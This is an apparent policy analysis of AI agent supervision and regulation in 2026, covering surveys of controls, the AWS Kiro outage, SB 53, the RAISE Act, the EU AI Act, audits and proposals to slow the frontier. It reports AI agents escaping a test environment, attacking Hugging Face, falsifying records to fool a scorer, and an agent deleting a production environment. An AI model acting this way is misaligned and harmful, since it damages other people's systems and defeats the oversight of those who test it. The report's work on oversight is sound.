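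That evidence comes from one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, but studies of open-source software also found little human review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged changes made by people working with AI received no outside review or comment. Some of these projects may have had nobody else to review the changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations working on AI and found that people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points.

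Teams may turn to AI reviewers because they already have too much to review. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) support that explanation, and it also fits what happened at the software company.

### How widely companies use agents, and how many have controls

In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 40% of respondents at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion said their company was scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) counts a company as scaling agents even if only one part of the business has reached that stage.

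Coding agents also add to what companies have to supervise. In the same survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI. A company that does this takes on the testing and repairs it would otherwise expect from the supplier.

The British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) is the best survey of controls by an organisation that does not sell AI or security products. It covered a representative sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. Of those using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had security practices to manage its risks, another 38% planned to introduce them within a year, and 31% had no such plans.

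The 24% figure includes businesses that had not yet started using AI, but the survey's other results put an upper limit on the share of AI users that had security practices for it. The whole group made up 31% of businesses, so about 7% of all businesses had such practices. Even if all of them were already using AI, they would be only about 35% of the 21% of businesses that had adopted it. Most British businesses are very small, however, so these results are a poor guide to the large companies in McKinsey's survey.

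ISACA (2026) surveyed more than 3,400 specialists in auditing, security and related fields about their own organisations. Only 36% said people approved most AI actions before they happened, and 20% did not know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm. More than half (56%) did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident.

An auditor who does not know may have a colleague who does, so the last result does not mean that 56% of organisations could not stop their systems. ISACA also sells AI training and qualifications, so it has an interest in finding a shortage of expertise. But even a good shutdown procedure helps little in an emergency if staff do not know about it.

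The share of organisations with a formal, comprehensive AI policy rose from 28% to 38% in a year, according to ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026). McKinsey found a slightly larger rise in large companies' use of agents, though the two surveys questioned different groups. However, a policy is the easiest control to introduce, and 39% of ISACA's respondents did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding its AI.

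### The outage at Amazon Web Services

Amazon develops AI agents and uses them in its own business. In December 2025 its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had an outage involving Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, according to a Financial Times report the following February. Reuters' summary of the report says that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes and that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage reportedly lasted 13 hours. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times had spoken to four people familiar with the matter.

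Amazon blamed "user error" rather than AI. It said someone had misconfigured a role (a set of access permissions), and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual changes. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon said it had received no customer enquiries about it. The company also denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS.

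Both accounts of the December outage may be right. The Financial Times reported that Kiro chose to delete the environment, but a person with the same permissions could also have deleted it. Stricter permissions could have prevented the deletion by either. If Amazon's explanation is correct, the outage was a failure to govern the agent, even if the agent worked as designed.

Afterwards Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which customers rely on. A second engineer now has a chance to notice excessive permissions before an agent or a person can use them. Reviews will slow some work, and they will help only if the second engineer has enough time to check the request properly.

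## Proposed remedies: laws, outside audits and a slower frontier

Amazon chose to require a second reviewer after its outage, but another company could choose not to. The remedies that gained support in 2026 would take some of these choices away from individual companies through laws, outside audits or an agreement to develop frontier models more slowly. Most apply to developers rather than their customers.

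### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and is strictest for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from outsiders and staff, and how they manage the dangers of using their own models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal use every three months, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

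California trusts companies to design their own precautions and gives public bodies some ways to check them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines this approach. A quarterly summary could have alerted the state to the agents escaping from OpenAI's test environment, but only if the people who wrote it had known about the escapes and considered them a catastrophic risk.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it puts anyone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Unauthorised access to weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a company that discovered a theft that hurt nobody would not have to report it on that ground. The same condition applies to losing control of a model, and nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this materially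 increases the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did falsify records, but apparently to fool an automatic scorer, so it is unclear whether this would have counted.

### The case against OpenAI

In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. No penalty appears to have followed.

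On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he called "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He sued for public nuisance and under the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Both grounds are much older than SB 53. Bonta may have turned to them partly because the threshold for reporting incidents is high.

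Bonta wants the court to order better monitoring and secure test environments, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He counts at least 80 incidents. Eighty violations would bring $200,000 in penalties, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though the court might not count each incident as one violation. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also asks for the profits from the allegedly risky practices. A small fine would not change how OpenAI tests its models, but a court order could.

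OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major developer had found. Bonta's office says the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested either side's claims. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53 in August, three months before the lawsuit.

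### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same computing power and revenue thresholds as California's law, but developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers must also register with a new state office, DIGIT, and face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. By early December, New York had opened its registration portal and its attorney general had announced a unit for AI cases (National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026)).

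A shorter reporting deadline helps only once the developer knows about an incident. OpenAI discovered three of its June incidents in August or September, so even under a 72-hour rule the affected organisations would not have been told for weeks. New York partly addresses this by letting anyone report a suspected incident to DIGIT, as WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* explains. Hugging Face, which noticed the attack a week before OpenAI did, could have used such a channel. The state is also considering a requirement for emergency shutdown mechanisms, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026).

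Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) says the Illinois law's duties resemble those in the other two states, but it adds independent audits of developers' compliance. The audits begin in 2028.

### The European Union's powers

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. They must also give each model and the physical infrastructure behind it an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. The Act does not tie "adequate" to RAND's security levels. Anthropic has said publicly that its security is not good enough for its best models, so European regulators may have to decide whether security that a developer calls insufficient can still be adequate under the Act.

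Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for a single violation.

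Before August the Commission had to rely on developers' goodwill. In May OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not secured access to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission now has the legal power to evaluate a model itself. It can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, and it was adding 38 people to the AI Office, according to Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

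The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models already on the market. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. The Commission does not appear to have fined either company.

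In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Anthropic's worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed that withdrawing a hosted model is practical. For an open-weight model, the Commission could only stop the developer from offering new copies in Europe. The AI Act mainly governs models that developers place on the European market, so it may not cover a research prototype like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

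### What the laws can reach

| Route or failure | What the laws add | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or leak of weights | A security duty in the EU, published security plans in California and New York | Nobody can retrieve a copy |
| Unauthorised use of a hosted model | Pressure to secure access | The intrusion may cause no reportable harm |
| Distillation | Security rules may discourage it | The distiller may be abroad and the student model small |
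| Independent reproduction | The same duties for the new developer if its model crosses the threshold | Training becomes cheaper |
| Failures in internal testing | Summaries, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | The developer must first notice the failure |
| Poor supervision by customers | Very little, since buying an AI product does not make a company a frontier developer | Permissions and human review |

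A fixed threshold for computing power will cover fewer models of a given ability as algorithms improve. If better algorithms continue to halve the computing power required every eight months, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using about 1.25 × 10²⁵ two years later. California and New York would not treat the later model as a frontier model. The EU presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose large-scale risks, so it would still cover the later model, but perhaps not an equally capable one trained a year after that. Legislators could lower the thresholds or base them on what models can do, which is harder to measure.

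### Congress and the states

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December, and many companies would prefer one to differing state laws. The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue CCIA expects from faster AI adoption.

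President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. Several of the order's other steps later stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

The main bill on catastrophic risks is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. It would require frontier developers to publish plans for severe risks, report incidents and accept review by independent verification organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own rules in these areas. Trahan released an outline in November that would preserve stricter state laws, but Obernolte had not agreed to her changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy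 Roundup*). Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, so her version has better prospects from January.

A broader draft from June would have required audits every six months and allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A violation lasting 60 days could therefore have drawn up to $60 million in penalties, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. But the draft would also have imposed a three-year ban on state laws about how developers build AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a three-year ban because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

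### Outside audits

A law that relies on companies' own reports needs somebody to check those reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine a whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. Auditors would see confidential material such as training processes, records of computing use and the internal workings of models. They would publish a summary and give the board the full report.

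Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1, which they recommend for all frontier developers, corresponds to the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. Level 2, which they propose as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more access to confidential information and a broader look at the company. At Level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither Level 3 nor Level 4 is feasible yet.

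METR's terms of access did not let it examine OpenAI's safeguards when it investigated the Hugging Face attack, but the proposed audits would include them.

Periodic audits can also miss early warning signs. OpenAI's agents left their first request for help in the package store on 12 May, 60 days before the attack began. Auditors who visited once every six months on a random date would have only about a one in three chance of visiting during those 60 days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want automated monitoring and extra reviews after serious incidents, alongside the periodic audits.

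Auditors also need to be independent of the companies that pay them. The proposal calls for disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people moving between auditing and AI companies, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Giving outsiders access also creates risk. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, reached unauthorised users through a contractor. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, and only on the company's premises.

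An earlier California bill, SB 1047, included outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 left audits out, but its sponsor, Scott Wiener, expects them to return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

An evaluator who works inside a company can watch training and tests as they happen. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

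OpenAI's own staff noticed the agents' message board, and the test continued. An embedded evaluator might also have noticed it in May or June, but would need more than access to the test. Evaluators should have the right to alert the company's board or a regulator, and preferably to pause a run until someone has investigated.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. If the auditors get enough access, they could expose weak security or poor supervision of internal tests. The accord does not bind the Chinese developers that publish open-weight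 models.

In his lawsuit, Bonta argues that OpenAI's public assurances about safety were deceptive. If a court agrees, a company that signs the voluntary accord and ignores it could face a similar claim under consumer protection law. That risk might also lead companies to promise less.

### Two proposals for a slower frontier

Besides discussing evaluators in his essay, Amodei wrote that developers "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", but that this did not mean halting training, as quoted by Freedom Bunker. He proposed that companies first coordinate their pace with each other, and that governments then cooperate worldwide. Employees also called for a slower pace in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*.

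Companies that agree to slow down need to define what they are slowing. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would agree on a limit and not cross it until they reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. They would then set the next limit, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*.

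To calculate the score, a tester gives the model a text it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This is the loss used in distillation, averaged over the N tokens of the text. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a typical probability of 37% (e^−0.99) and GPT-4 gave it 40%.

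OpenAI saw major new abilities in hacking and mathematics when perplexity fell below 0.8. Pachocki expects more between 0.68 and 0.70, where the typical probability given to the correct next token is about 50%, but does not know what they will be. A limit on perplexity could therefore stop developers before they reach abilities that nobody has thought to test for. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured these scores on its own internal code, so other companies cannot reproduce them.

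### Whether anyone could check a limit

Scores from different developers are not directly comparable, as Microsoft's AI chief pointed out in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. One reason is that developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model scores 0.90 per token with tokens that average four characters, and another scores 1.00 with tokens that average five. Per character, the scores are 0.225 and 0.20, so the second model predicts the text better despite its worse score per token.

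An outside evaluator could solve this problem by keeping a secret text, running every developer's model on it and comparing the scores per character. The evaluator would need access to unreleased models and a way to confirm that the developer was not hiding a better one. Records of how the developer uses its chips would help, because they would make a large training run hard to hide.

A bigger problem is that perplexity measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses most of what reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning add. As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's own figures put GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 close together, although almost three years of progress separate them. A limit set just below GPT-4's score might have allowed nearly all of that progress. Such a limit could also miss a distilled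 model, which usually learns from its teacher late in training.

Pachocki acknowledges these weaknesses and wants to combine perplexity with other measurements. He did not propose a first limit or a date. He gave one example of a milestone, a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but did not say how to measure it or who would verify it (International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026)). No other developer had publicly agreed to the plan when he announced it.

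### The case against these remedies

Trump's main argument for limiting regulation is that the United States must stay ahead of China. *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (Reason, 2025) quotes him as wanting a single federal standard so that "nobody will ever be able to compete with America". American restrictions would not bind Chinese developers, several of which publish their best models with weak safeguards. If Chinese developers took the lead, dangerous abilities might first appear in models that anyone could download, before American companies had a stronger model to help defenders. The United States would also lose influence over any later international rules.

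This is a good argument against a long pause by American companies alone, but a much weaker one against audits, security duties or incident reports, which take relatively little time and could prevent China from stealing a model. The administration has also been willing to help its rival. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipments of the H200, one of its advanced chips.

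Others expect regulation to benefit large companies. Large companies have lawyers who can deal with many state laws, while a start-up may have none. Reason asks its readers to consider why Anthropic wants regulation. The $500 million revenue threshold protects small developers from the heaviest duties in California and New York, but a limit that applied to everyone would still restrict them. Such a limit could preserve the leaders' position by stopping a newcomer from overtaking them. An agreement among competitors to restrict their products could also break competition law unless the government approved it.

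Outside audits would be useful even if the danger is exaggerated, as some critics think, because auditors could also find that a danger was smaller than a developer claimed. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 did not come true, and its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test with impossible tasks and without the usual safeguards. Describing a product as dangerously powerful may also impress investors, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. The critics have a reasonable case against treating every alarming test as a forecast, but OpenAI's marketing cannot explain the Hugging Face attack, because Hugging Face detected it on its own systems before OpenAI announced anything.

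### Does a slowdown buy time?

Suppose the leading developers pause for P months just before they would have reached some dangerous ability. Open-weight developers normally follow L months behind. Let d be the share of the followers' progress that depends on the leaders, through distillation or copied methods, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. Then

delay before the ability becomes public = d × P

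leaders' head start = L − (1 − d) × P

With a lag of six months and a pause of three, the results are as follows.

| Followers' dependence on the leaders | Public gets the ability later by | Leaders' remaining head start |
|---|---|---|
| None (d = 0) | 0 months | 3 months |
| Half (d = 0.5) | 1.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Complete (d = 1) | 3 months | 6 months |

If the followers don't depend on the leaders at all, the pause only narrows the gap between them. Software maintainers would then have the stronger model for three months, rather than six, before attackers got a similar one. If the followers depend completely on the leaders, the pause delays everyone equally.

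Nobody has measured d. Chinese developers' large distillation campaigns suggest it is above zero, and their own advances in algorithms suggest it is below one. It may also vary with the kind of pause. Withholding a finished model prevents others from distilling it even if the developer continues its research, whereas a pause in training leaves existing models available to copy.

A pause also gives the leaders the full P months to fix their own test environments, whatever the followers do. So even at d = 0, a slowdown gives them time to guard against accidents such as the Hugging Face attack, which came from a leading developer's unreleased model. OpenAI used its autumn pause for such repairs. Its two announced training pauses in 2026 lasted 25 days in total, about a fifth of a four-month lag, and covered only part of its work, so its lead over open models probably shrank very little.

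OpenAI's closest competitors are in the United States and may be only weeks behind, which is why Amodei and Pachocki both want a common agreement. A longer slowdown would probably need China too. On 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with common approaches to testing and independent oversight (Business Standard). Until China accepts limits that outsiders can check, export controls on chips could preserve more of the American lead during a pause by slowing Chinese progress that does not depend on American models.
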